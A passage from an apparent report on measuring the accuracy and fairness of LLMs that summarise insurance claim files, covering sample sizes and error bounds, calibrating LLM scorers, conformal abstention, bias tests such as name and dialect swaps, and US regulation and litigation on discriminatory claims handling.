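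Extra runs are fairly cheap. Lieberthal and colleagues' prototype cost between $0.50 and $5 per claim, so 3,000 runs would cost $1,500 to $15,000. By comparison, two experts who each review 1,000 files at 15 minutes per file need a total of 500 hours.

The same files can be used to compare the LLM with adjusters. A separate group of adjusters should handle them without the LLM and in their normal working time. Suppose the LLM makes material errors on 23 files and the adjusters on 30, including 8 files on which both are wrong. Only the 37 files on which one was right and the other wrong help to show which is more accurate. The LLM was right on 22 of these and the adjusters on 15. This gap of 7 could easily be chance, since the typical random gap is about 6 (the square root of 37).

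Equal error rates would not mean equal risk either, because adjusters' errors are usually more scattered than an LLM's.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the LLM makes no material errors on a simple random sample of 1,000 independent files. If its true error rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p) to the power 1,000. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the insurer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.3%. For any large sample with no errors, the 95% upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of files (the rule of three). For an insurer that processes 200,000 files a year, a rate of 0.3% could mean 600 files with material errors annually.

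Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for harm. The same question applies to insurers, because experts who only skim the files will find few omissions.

The rule of three also assumes that each file is an independent test of the system. Claims from one storm, or letters from one chain of repair shops, may share features that the LLM misreads. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. If the 1,000 files come in 50 groups of 20 and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the files provide about as much information as 208 independent ones. The upper bound then rises to about 1.4%,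 or nearly 2,900 bad files a year.

| Test result | Upper 95% bound | Bad files a year at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No errors in 50 independent files | 5.8% | 11,600 |
| No errors in 1,000 files in groups of 20 | 1.4% | 2,900 |
| 10 errors in 1,000 independent files | 1.7% | 3,400 |
| No errors in 1,000 independent files | 0.3% | 600 |
| No errors in 2,995 independent files | 0.1% | 200 |

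The correlation is hard to know in advance, and a test with no errors gives no information about it, so an insurer has to estimate it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, found that when LLMs extracted data from receipts and forms, errors tended to occur in the same documents, which produced design effects of 1.84 to 2.45. An insurer that counts extracted facts instead of files could therefore have about half the evidence it thinks it has.

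A set of synthetic files can be much less informative than its size suggests. *KinyaMed* (2026), a medical language dataset, generates many test cases from a small set of seed phrases, so its effective sample size is closer to the number of phrases than to the number of cases. Similarly, 1,000 synthetic claims written from 40 templates might estimate an error rate little more precisely than 40 claims would.

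A strict test can also reject a good system. An LLM with a true error rate of 0.1% has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 independent files without a material error. In *KinyaMed*'s calculations, about 368 cases are enough to show that the error rate is below 1% if no errors occur. If the true rate is 0.5%, the test needs 2,470 cases to have an 80% chance of passing.

Setting separate limits for separate kinds of error also requires more files. With five limits, each tested at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one false pass can be well above 5%. As Lonkar suggests, the insurer can divide the 5% among the five limits. Each limit then needs 99% confidence, and showing a rate below 0.3% takes about 1,530 clean files instead of 1,000.

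### Weighting errors by cost

Actuaries usually estimate losses by multiplying how often they occur (frequency) by how much they cost on average (severity). The same method works for an LLM's errors. Suppose the hypothetical insurer estimates the following:

| Error | Files a year | Average cost | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small mistake in the payment | 1,200 | $300 | $360,000 |
| Wrong part-payment | 600 | $2,000 | $1,200,000 |
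| Wrongful denial | 200 | $15,000 | $3,000,000 |

The LLM makes material errors on 2,000 files, or 1%, at a total cost of $4.56 million. A new version reduces the small mistakes to 400 but increases wrongful denials to 300. The number of files with material errors drops to 1,300, but the total cost rises to $5.82 million, so an insurer that looked only at the error rate would adopt the worse version.

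These costs should include losses to policyholders as well as to the insurer, and underpayments should not cancel overpayments. Some harms, such as delayed medical treatment, are hard to price. Lonkar advises using dollar amounts only where evidence supports them and otherwise reporting how often errors occur at each level of severity.

Severity is often harder to estimate than frequency, because the most expensive errors are rare. If 200 of the year's 200,000 files are wrongful denials, a random sample of 1,000 files would contain one on average. If the LLM suggests denial in 20,000 files, a random sample of 1,000 of those would contain about 10. Even this sample might miss a $1 million injury claim. One such claim among the 200 wrongful denials would raise their average cost from $15,000 to about $20,000, so the insurer should check the largest claims separately.

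### Varying the wording and the order of documents

The team can run some tests without knowing the correct answers. It can shuffle the documents in a file, reword a letter without changing its meaning, or rephrase the insurer's instructions, and check whether the LLM's suggestion changes. Suppose two document orders produce different suggestions on 6% of files. Unless both suggestions are acceptable, at least one in each pair is wrong, so the average error rate across the two orders is at least 3%. Identical suggestions are much weaker evidence of accuracy, because the LLM may be wrong both times.

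The team should also remove decisive information, such as the page that gives the date of loss, and check that the LLM reports it as missing. A person should read each altered file before the team counts the result, because poor edits can spoil the test. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) automatically deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations. In a later check of 33 edited messages, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 still contained enough information to answer.

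*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) planted errors to test evaluators and also included 60 harmless edits, such as adding a zero to the end of a decimal. This is a good safeguard because it checks whether the evaluators are reacting to the errors or to any change.

### Using a second LLM to score the first

Expert time limits the size of a study, so many developers have a second LLM do the scoring. Its mistakes will bias the result, but the insurer can correct for them if it knows two rates. Sensitivity is the share of bad summaries that the scorer flags, and specificity is the share of good summaries that it passes. The flagged summaries include real errors and false alarms:

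flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the second LLM flags 4% of summaries, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The true error rate is then 0.02/0.78, or about 2.6%. Nearly half of the flags are false alarms, and the second LLM misses a fifth of the real errors. The estimate also depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 97%, the same 4% flag rate would imply a true error rate of only 1.3%.

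*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the share of summaries the scorer flags, its sensitivity and its specificity. Suppose the scorer reads 10,000 summaries, and the insurer has measured its sensitivity on 100 bad summaries and its specificity on 500 good ones. The interval for the error rate runs from about 0.7% to 4.1%, or from 1,300 to 8,100 files a year. If experts had instead scored 600 randomly chosen summaries, the interval would have been narrower, at about 1.3 percentage points either way. For rare errors, calibrating a second LLM can therefore take more expert work than it saves.

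The second LLM is more useful for choosing which summaries the experts read. Of the 10,000 summaries, they could read all 400 that it flagged and a random 600 of the 9,600 that it passed. They would find about 205 errors in the first group and 3 in the second. Three errors in 600 would imply 48 across all 9,600 passed summaries, for a total of 253 errors, or 2.5%. The margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.0 if they read 1,000 summaries at random. Because experts decide every case they count, this estimate doesn't depend on a previous measurement of the LLM's sensitivity or specificity.

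### How reliable LLM scorers are

An insurer should give an LLM scorer the whole claim file. Ghafouri planted 416 errors, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test, in logs of AI agents' work on de-identified patient records. When six LLM scorers saw only the agent's final answer, they wrongly flagged 56% of correct runs and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. When they also saw the agent's actions and the patient data it had retrieved, they wrongly flagged only 7% and were much better at distinguishing good runs from bad ones. Combining the LLMs with a rule-based checker that had the full patient record caught 97% of the planted errors, so ordinary software should check whatever it can, such as dates and policy limits.

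Even with the source material, LLM scorers are poor at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight scorer designs on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. The scorers rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one worked better, but it caught only 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. A single prompt with similar instructions caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

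These rates make the correction formula very fragile. If the fact-listing method flagged 4% of an insurer's summaries, the corrected omission rate would be about 5.9%. If the single prompt flagged 4%, the formula would give an impossible negative rate. *OmitEHR* suggests that specialised software can do better. In a test of only 25 summaries, both clinicians confirmed 28.4% of the possible omissions the software found, compared with 6.8% of those from an LLM-based method.

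An LLM scorer that usually agrees with people can still overstate the error rate. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers to legal questions, but the LLM rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, often for lack of detail. If it rejected correct claim summaries at the same rate, it would flag about 16% of a set in which only 1% had errors, and nearly all of those flags would be false.

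Other scorers are too lenient. Afrasyab had four LLMs judge whether replies to the shortened medical messages showed appropriate caution. The LLMs approved 66% to 84% of a sample of 50 replies, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The LLMs also tended to favour replies from models made by their own company, so an insurer should avoid using one vendor's models to both write and score replies.

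An LLM's measured agreement with people also depends on which people provide the ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one LLM's scores for 1,600 summaries with two sets of human ratings. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. A vendor that advertises agreement with "human reviewers" should specify who they were.

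A scorer's error rates can change when the model it scores changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the value for one scorer was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. Using the same correction for two models can make the worse one look better, so an insurer comparing an old model with its replacement needs expert-checked output from both.

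### Letting the model abstain

An LLM that could abstain in doubtful cases would be safer than one that always answered. At the hypothetical insurer, the LLM would abstain by withholding its suggestion and telling the adjuster to read the full file. The insurer needs a confidence score for each suggestion, perhaps from the model's token probabilities or from agreement between runs, and a cut-off below which the LLM abstains.

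According to Lonkar, reviewing an output is worth the cost if the probability that the output is right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the error rate that remains after review, c is the cost of review and L is the loss from an error. If a review costs $10, an error costs $2,000 and reviewers leave 0.5% of cases wrong, the cut-off is 99%. If an error costs only $100, the cut-off is 89.5%. Using one cut-off for all claims would therefore mean too much review of small claims or too little review of large ones.

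The rule works only if a score of 99% means the output is right 99% of the time. Conformal prediction avoids this requirement by setting the cut-off from past cases. The insurer takes 1,000 files with known correct decisions and records the score the LLM gave the correct decision in each. Suppose 95% of those scores were at least 0.08. For a new file, the system keeps every decision (pay, pay part or deny) that scores at least 0.08. The resulting set will include the correct decision about 95% of the time. If only one decision remains, the LLM suggests it. Otherwise, it abstains.

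That 95% applies to all files together, so the LLM could be wrong on more than 5% of the files where it makes a suggestion. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with earlier methods that limit the probability that a model both answers and is wrong. If that limit is 1% and the LLM answers only 20% of files, up to 5% of its answers could be wrong. An insurer needs a limit on the error rate among the answers the LLM gives, which *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also aims to provide.

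Under a rule Gurram describes, the insurer picks the lowest cut-off at which (1 + errors)/(1 + accepted cases) is within its limit. Suppose the limit is 1%. With a cut-off of 0.90, the LLM answers 700 of the 1,000 test files and makes 5 errors, which gives 6/701, or 0.86%. With a cut-off of 0.85, it answers 800 and makes 9 errors, which gives 1.25%. The insurer would choose 0.90, and adjusters would read about 240 of each day's 800 files in full without a suggestion.

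The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means the test files and future files could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. A cold snap, a new policy form or a model update can break this assumption. Claims that share causes of error weaken the guarantee even in normal conditions. When Gurram applied a careful version of the rule to 13,859 data fields from 800 receipts, the error rate averaged 9.6%, just under the 10% limit, but it exceeded the limit in 47.5% of random splits of the data. A stricter method that treated each receipt as one unit let the system accept only 6% of fields.

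A guarantee on the overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in one group. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) had GPT-4.1 extract facts from drug labels. It was 97.7% accurate overall, so their method accepted every fact under a 5% error limit. But its accuracy was only 74.3% on the section about children's use of the drugs, and when that section had its own limit, the method rejected every fact in it.

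On radiology reports, where the models were overconfident, the method was set to limit errors among accepted extractions to 10%. It rejected 19.6% of extractions from Llama 4 Maverick and 59.3% from GPT-4.1, but about 13% and 12% of the accepted extractions, respectively, were still wrong. Insurers should test any such guarantee on new files before relying on it.

Most of these methods handle separate facts or decisions, but a summary can be partly right. *CARE* (2026) adapts them to medical summaries by flagging sentences that may be invented and showing reviewers facts that may be missing. In a preliminary study, reviewers caught more omissions without taking longer. This approach seems more practical for claims than withholding a whole summary because of one doubtful sentence.

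### How much testing is enough

The Actuarial Standards Board requires "sufficient testing" but, like the insurance regulators, sets no sample size, confidence level or maximum error rate. An actuary can therefore describe testing as sufficient whether it covered 50 files or 5,000.

There are good reasons to leave the minimum amount of evidence and the error limit to judgement. A tool that sorts incoming post needs less evidence than one that suggests denials, so a single minimum would be too strict for the first or too weak for the second. The Actuarial Standards Board removed a provision on safety margins from its final modeling standard partly because margins suit some purposes and not others. A fixed error limit would also depend on how each insurer defines a material error, so an insurer could pass by narrowing its definition. Small insurers would bear the highest cost per claim. Two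 experts would need about 1,500 hours to check 2,995 files, and a small insurer may not receive that many claims in a year.

The main argument for a minimum standard is that people's judgement is least reliable when they want to launch the system. A common standard would also let examiners compare insurers and help actuaries resist pressure to approve a weak test.

Drug regulation shows that a fixed convention need not set an acceptable rate of harm. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require the rule of three to estimate the maximum risk of a side effect that never appeared in trials. The rule can overstate the risk when trials include few patients. If insurers used it, this would give them a useful incentive to test more files.

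A minimum amount of evidence is therefore easier to justify than a universal error limit. A standard could require insurers to test any LLM that could affect a claim decision on at least 300 randomly chosen files, which gives an upper bound of 1% on the error rate if the files are independent and no material errors are found. Two experts could check them in 150 hours. The insurer would set its own maximum error rate before the test, then report the number of errors, the upper bound and its allowance for files that share causes of error. Very small insurers could check all their files instead. An insurer could still choose a lenient limit, but it would have to tell the examiner that it had accepted, for example, up to 2,000 files with material errors a year.

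## Testing for unfair and harmful outcomes

An insurer that knows only its LLM's overall error rate can't tell which customers the errors affect. Suppose 20,000 of the hypothetical insurer's 200,000 files come from people writing in a second language, and the LLM makes material errors on 5% of those files and 0.56% of the rest. Each group then has about 1,000 bad files a year. The overall error rate is 1%, which the insurer may have decided to accept, but people writing in a second language are about nine times as likely to get a bad summary.

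A small random sample could easily miss material errors in files from second-language writers. A sample of 300 files would include about 30 from these writers. If the LLM makes material errors on 5% of such files, there is a 21% chance that it would make none on those 30 (0.95 to the power 30).

### How an LLM can treat groups differently

An insurer can leave race out of a GLM, but the claim file given to an LLM has the claimant's name on nearly every page, along with the address and the claimant's own letters. The LLM's training text links names, neighbourhoods and ways of writing to groups of people, and those links can affect its suggestions even if the output never mentions race. Blanking out the name leaves the other clues in the file. An invoice for a wheelchair ramp suggests a disability, and a list of damaged furniture gives a fair idea of income.

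An LLM can also harm a group without responding to its members' identity. People with disabilities often have long medical histories, and LLMs are more likely to omit something from a long file. Applicants whose clinic uses an old scanner may get worse summaries than those whose doctors keep electronic records. Testing only whether the LLM responds to identity would miss both problems.

### Harms outside the NAIC's definition

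The NAIC Supplement counts a denial, delay or other adverse outcome as an "Adverse Consumer Outcome" only if it violates insurance standards, but a lawful error can still do a lot of harm. Suppose a summary wrongly lists a roof repair estimate as missing. The adjuster asks for it again, and the claim takes three weeks longer but still meets the state's deadline. The family spends those weeks under a leaking roof, but the insurer may not have broken any rule. Even if this happened twice as often to people who sent translated letters, the insurer could report no Adverse Consumer Outcomes.

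Hilton reported that the Model Bulletin intentionally leaves bias and harm undefined and concentrates on outcomes that violate established standards. This makes sense for enforcement, because regulators can penalise only what the law forbids. Version 5.0 of the Supplement also dropped an earlier definition of "Degree of Potential Harm to Consumers", but the questionnaire on high-risk models still covers the potential for "adverse consumer impact", an undefined phrase that seems wide enough to include the leaking roof. An insurer would do better to record every adverse outcome caused by an error and let its lawyers decide later which ones were illegal.

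### Comparing outcomes between groups

The simplest test compares how often the insurer approves claims from each group. For example, an insurer might approve 1,840 of 2,000 claims (92%) from group A and 1,700 of 2,000 (85%) from group B.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval ratio | 85% ÷ 92% | 0.92 |
| Denial ratio | 15% ÷ 8% | 1.9 |
| Difference in standard errors | 7 points ÷ 1.01 points | 6.9 |

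Group B's claims are nearly twice as likely to be denied, but the approval ratio for the same 4,000 decisions is 0.92. That is well above the threshold in the four-fifths rule, which US employment agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring tests. Under that rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

The four-fifths rule is a poor fit for claims because insurers approve most of them. If an insurer approves 92% of group A's claims, group B would fail the rule only if its approval rate dropped below 73.6%. At that point, group B's denial rate would be 3.3 times group A's.

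The third measure shows whether chance could explain the gap. Overall, the insurer approved 88.5% of the claims. If that were the true rate for both groups, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of 0.885 × 0.115 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000), or about 1.01 percentage points. The gap is nearly seven standard errors, so it is almost certainly not due to chance.

But statistical significance depends heavily on the number of claims. With 100 claims in each group, the same 7-point gap would be only about 1.6 standard errors. With 100,000 in each, even a 0.3-point gap would be significant, though it might matter much less. An insurer should report the size of the gap as well as its significance, and give denial rates alongside approval rates.

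None of these measures explains the gap. Suppose the claims were of two kinds:

| | Group A: approved / claims | Group B: approved / claims | Approval rate in both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storm damage | 1,672 / 1,760 | 1,140 / 1,200 | 95% |
| Slow leaks | 168 / 240 | 560 / 800 | 70% |
| All claims | 1,840 / 2,000 | 1,700 / 2,000 | 92% and 85% |

The two groups have identical approval rates within each kind of claim. The whole gap arises because group B files more claims for slow leaks, which policies often exclude.

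That would rule out one explanation, but it would not show that the system is fair. The LLM might be misreading the exclusion for slow leaks, in which case group B would suffer most of the wrongful denials. Analysts also need to avoid comparing only claims that the LLM marked "suspicious". If the LLM marked group B's claims too readily, that comparison would hide the bias.

### Estimating race from surname and address

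Most insurers don't record customers' race, so they have to estimate it before they can compare outcomes. The usual method in US fair-lending work is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from census figures on the race of people with a given surname, then adjusts for where the customer lives:

P(race given surname and area) is proportional to P(race given surname) × P(area given race)

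If half the people with a customer's surname are Black and half are white, the surname alone gives even odds that the customer is Black. If the customer's neighbourhood is home to 10 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 of every 100,000 white Americans, the odds become 5 to 1, an estimated probability of 83%. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated.

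Random mistakes in these estimates make a real gap look smaller. Suppose 90% of the customers the method puts in group A belong there, and 80% of those it puts in group B do. If the true approval rates were 92% for group A and 85% for group B, the insurer would measure 91.3% and 86.4%. The 7-point gap would look like 4.9 points.

BISG's mistakes are rarely random. It tends to classify Black customers in mostly white suburbs as white. If those customers also have newer homes and fewer denials, the people it still classifies as Black will have worse results than Black customers overall, and the gap between Black and white customers will look too large. Charles River Associates, a consultancy, tested BISG in 2014 on mortgage records that listed borrowers' race. When it required an 80% probability before assigning a race, BISG correctly identified only 24% of Black borrowers. A lenders' trade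 group paid for the study, but a strict cut-off on a moderately informative estimate will miss many people no matter who runs the test.

Using the probabilities as weights avoids the cut-off, and the customer above counts as 0.83 of a Black customer and 0.17 of a white one. The weighted results can still be biased. The best check is to ask a sample of customers to volunteer their race and compare their answers with the estimates. BISG does not estimate disability, which an insurer would have to identify from medical files or from customers themselves.

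### Changing only a name or a dialect

A more direct test for bias is to give the LLM two versions of a file that differ only in a clue to the claimant's identity. Suppose the insurer prepares 1,000 pairs, with a name common among white Americans in one version and a name common among Black Americans in the other. The LLM's suggestion differs between the two versions in 40 pairs. It is harsher on the file with the Black-associated name in 30 of these and harsher on the other file in 10. If the name had no effect, the gap between these counts would typically be about 6 (the square root of 40). The actual gap is 20, so the name probably matters. The net effect is 20 additional harsh suggestions per 1,000 files, or 2 percentage points.

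If the 40 changes had split evenly, the result would have suggested instability rather than bias against one group. Running identical files twice gives a baseline for that instability.

A name can appear on hundreds of pages, in email addresses and in scanned signatures. The insurer should change every instance, because one invoice with the old name may make the file look fraudulent. Names are also associated with age and social class, so the insurer should use many names for each group.

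A model can respond differently when a prompt states a person's race than when a name implies it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tests the two separately, using medical cases that vary the patient's race (four groups) and sex (two) and keep the rest of the prompt fixed. Earlier research had found no effect from explicit labels, so the study's first hypothesis was that labels would not change pain ratings or recommendations for strong opioids. Its second was that models would rate pain lower and recommend strong opioids less often when only the name suggested that a patient was not white. The study also tests models with step-by-step reasoning on and off, and adds 50 cases written by clinicians to an initial six. Insurers should also test labels and names separately, because injury claims always include a name but rarely state race, and a developer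 may have trained a model to be careful only when race is explicit.

Dialect is harder to change than a name without changing the facts. In African American English, "the pipe be leaking" means it leaks regularly, while "the pipe leaking" means it is leaking now. Many homeowners' policies exclude repeated leaks, so an editor who rewrote the first sentence as "the pipe is leaking" would change a fact that could decide the claim. Someone who knows the dialect should check each pair. The first sentence would also make a good accuracy test, because an LLM that confused the two meanings could cause a wrongful payment or denial.

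Swap tests measure only the effect of the clue that was changed. If an LLM misreads an exclusion that mainly affects older houses, and one group owns more of those houses, swapping names would not reveal the resulting disparity.

### Comparing error rates by group

To find that kind of problem, the insurer has to compare the LLM's output with expert answers for each group. It should separate errors that help the customer from errors that hurt, because equal accuracy can hide unequal harm. Suppose experts check 1,000 files from each group:

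| Wrong suggestions | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too generous | 24 | 8 |
| Too harsh | 6 | 22 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

The LLM is 97% accurate for both groups, but group B gets nearly four times as many suggestions that are too harsh.

Expert file review is the most informative of the tests because it shows whether each decision was right, which an outcome ratio doesn't measure. It is also the most expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%, the insurer needs about 2,300 files from each of the two groups. If two experts each spent 15 minutes on every one of those 4,600 files, the review would take about 2,300 hours of their combined time.

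A sensible insurer would therefore start with the cheap tests. It can compare outcomes across all 200,000 files without expert review, and it can run thousands of name swaps for the cost of computing and some checking. Experts can then review the kinds of claim where those tests found a gap, along with a random sample of the others.

### What experiments on LLMs have found

Little experimental evidence has been published on LLM bias in insurance claims. The closest comes from mortgage lending. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang (2024) took real loan applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and gave them to commercial LLMs. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. On average, a Black applicant needed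 a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant to have the same chance of approval. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap and reduced the gap in interest rates.

Other experiments found bias in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2 on 70 kinds of hypothetical decision, varying the person's age, sex and race. Without corrective instructions, the model favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured people over 60. The effects were generally smaller when only a name implied race and sex.

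Realistic details can also stop an instruction against bias from working. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on hiring and found that simple instructions against bias worked in a test without realistic details. When the prompt included details such as a company's name and a description of its culture, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates. An insurer could not assume that the successful instruction from the mortgage study would work in its claims prompt.

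*AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which language models judged hypothetical defendants from short statements alone. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard American English. When asked about Black people directly, the newer models gave much more favourable descriptions, which suggests that training had suppressed open prejudice more than hidden prejudice.

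All of these experiments used models that are at least a year old, and none tested a model on a full claim file. Their results conflict even on the direction of racial bias. An insurer therefore can't rely on a reassuring result from another model or prompt, and should run swap tests on the exact system it plans to use.

### Colorado's and New York's testing rules

Colorado's SB 21-169, passed in 2021, is the strongest US rule on discrimination by insurers' algorithms. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Prepares to Regulate AI and Big Data in Insurance*, the law makes insurers responsible for testing external consumer data, and the algorithms and predictive models they use, for unfair discrimination based on characteristics including race, religion, sex, disability and gender identity. External data means nontraditional information, such as shopping habits or social media activity.

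Colorado's law covers claims management as well as underwriting and pricing, but the state has applied it through rules for specific types of insurance. Its governance regulation took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and the state extended it to private car and health insurers in October 2025. The regulation requires these insurers to have a written framework for finding and correcting unfair discrimination. It does not cover home insurance, so the hypothetical insurer's burst-pipe claims fall outside it.

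A separate Colorado draft from September 2023 proposed a specific test for life insurers. Insurers would estimate applicants' race with a version of BISG that adds first names, then look for statistically significant differences in approval rates. A difference of 5 percentage points or more would require further testing to find which variables caused it. The 7-point gap in the earlier example would exceed this threshold even though it passes the four-fifths rule. Colorado does not appear to have adopted a final version.

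New York's rule is guidance on existing law. In *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers*, Bailey (2024) described the January 2024 proposal from the state's Department of Financial Services, under which insurers would be expected to test models and variables for fairness before using them in underwriting and pricing. The department adopted the final version that July as Circular Letter No. 7, and no later letter appears to have replaced it.

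Under the letter, an insurer first checks whether its AI system or external data has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. It then searches for an alternative that would meet the same business need with less effect on the group. The letter suggests several measures, including approval ratios, odds of denial and significance tests. Insurers don't have to collect data on race and may use reasonable statistical estimates instead.

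Neither Colorado nor New York wrote its rules with free text in mind. Colorado's definition of an algorithm includes a computational process that informs human decisions, so it covers an LLM that suggests a payment. But the state's rules concern algorithms that use external consumer data, so they may not apply to an LLM that reads only the policy, the invoices and the claimant's letters. They would apply if the LLM also read a vendor's credit-based score. New York's letter could cover an LLM that extracts facts for a life insurance underwriter, but it does not apply to claims.

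Both approaches also need an outcome that the insurer can quantify, such as an approval or a price. An insurer can test an LLM's suggestions this way, but finding omissions in a summary requires expert review, which neither Colorado's draft test nor New York's suggested measures describe.

### Risk-based differences and outcome tests

Actuaries traditionally consider a price fair if it matches the expected cost of insuring someone. On this view, a price difference between racial groups is not unfair discrimination if it follows from differences in risk. State law often reflects the same idea. Illinois, for example, forbids unfair racial discrimination between risks of the same class or with essentially the same hazard. Under ASOP No. 12, actuaries may also use a risk characteristic that is related to expected outcomes without proving that it causes them.

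Competition gives a practical argument for this view. Suppose one set of homes costs an average of $1,000 a year to insure and another costs $1,300. An insurer that charges everyone $1,150 will lose the owners of the first set to a competitor that charges $1,000, and will then have to charge the remaining customers $1,300 anyway.

Critics answer that accurate predictions can perpetuate past discrimination. People's addresses and credit scores partly reflect who could once get a mortgage. These critics want insurers to test for gaps in outcomes between groups and, if they find one, look for an equally useful model that produces a smaller gap. The related legal doctrine is disparate impact, under which a neutral policy can be unlawful if it harms a protected group without adequate justification. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating someone differently because of race.

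Insurers and civil rights groups have fought over disparate impact in housing for more than a decade. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted its disparate impact rule in 2013, and two insurance trade groups quickly challenged it in court (Consumer Finance Monitor, *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule*, 2026). In 2015 the Supreme Court held, 5 to 4, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. HUD changed the rule in 2020, partly to clarify how it applied to state insurance laws (Federal Register, 2026).

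HUD proposed removing the rule altogether in January 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and other groups opposed this in NFHA's *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026). In September, NFHA (2026) reported that 14 state attorneys general had issued guidance saying that federal and state civil rights protections remained enforceable. It also said the Trump administration was still moving to eliminate the standard. Removing HUD's rule would not overturn the Supreme Court's reading of the Act but would leave courts with less guidance on how to apply it.

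The actuarial argument is strong for prices and much weaker for claims. Once a pipe has burst, the policy determines what the insurer owes, and a customer from a group with higher expected losses isn't owed any less. Differences in risk can't justify extraction errors either. If an LLM more often misses the date when applicants from one group quit smoking, those applicants pay more than others with the same risk, which is unfair by the actuaries' own definition. People on both sides of this dispute should therefore support comparing error rates by group.

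Fraud screening is harder to classify because it predicts something about the customer after the claim has arrived. It can also produce data that wrongly appear to support its predictions. Suppose two groups each file 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and the insurer investigates a random 10% of claims from the first group and 20% from the second. It will find about 20 frauds in the first group and 40 in the second. A model trained on those results could predict twice as much fraud in the second group, although the rates are the same, and send even more of that group's claims for investigation.

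Outcome tests also have a weakness. The gap between groups A and B disappeared once the comparison separated storm damage from slow leaks, so an insurer under pressure to equalise the totals might start deciding similar claims differently. The Supreme Court similarly warned in 2015 that liability based on a statistical disparity alone could push defendants towards racial quotas. When a test finds a gap, the insurer should have to investigate it and explain it with evidence about the claims themselves.

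### Lawsuits over claims handling

The leading case on algorithms and race in claims handling is *Huskey v. State Farm*. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, filed it in December 2022, and a second Black homeowner, Riian Wynn, joined in March 2023. The plaintiffs allege disparate impact from State Farm's automated tools for screening claims, not deliberate prejudice, though lawyers sometimes discuss the case together with disparate-treatment cases. The tools they describe date from 2018 or earlier, so the case concerns conventional software for detecting fraud and sorting claims, not LLMs.

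The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) sets out their evidence. Wynn had a white neighbour who was also insured with State Farm and whose roof suffered similar damage in the same storm. She alleges that her own claim took about three months longer and paid for less. The plaintiffs also cite a 2021 survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest:

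| Experience | White customers | Black customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim processed within a month | 39% | 30% |
| Asked for more documents | 46% | 64% |
| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% |

The first two differences were significant at the 5% and 1% levels, and the third only at the 10% level. The first two would fail the four-fifths rule, which the court did not apply, with ratios of 0.77 for quick processing and 0.67 for avoiding a request for more documents (36% ÷ 54%). Neither measure counts denials, so an insurer that monitored only approval rates would miss both differences.

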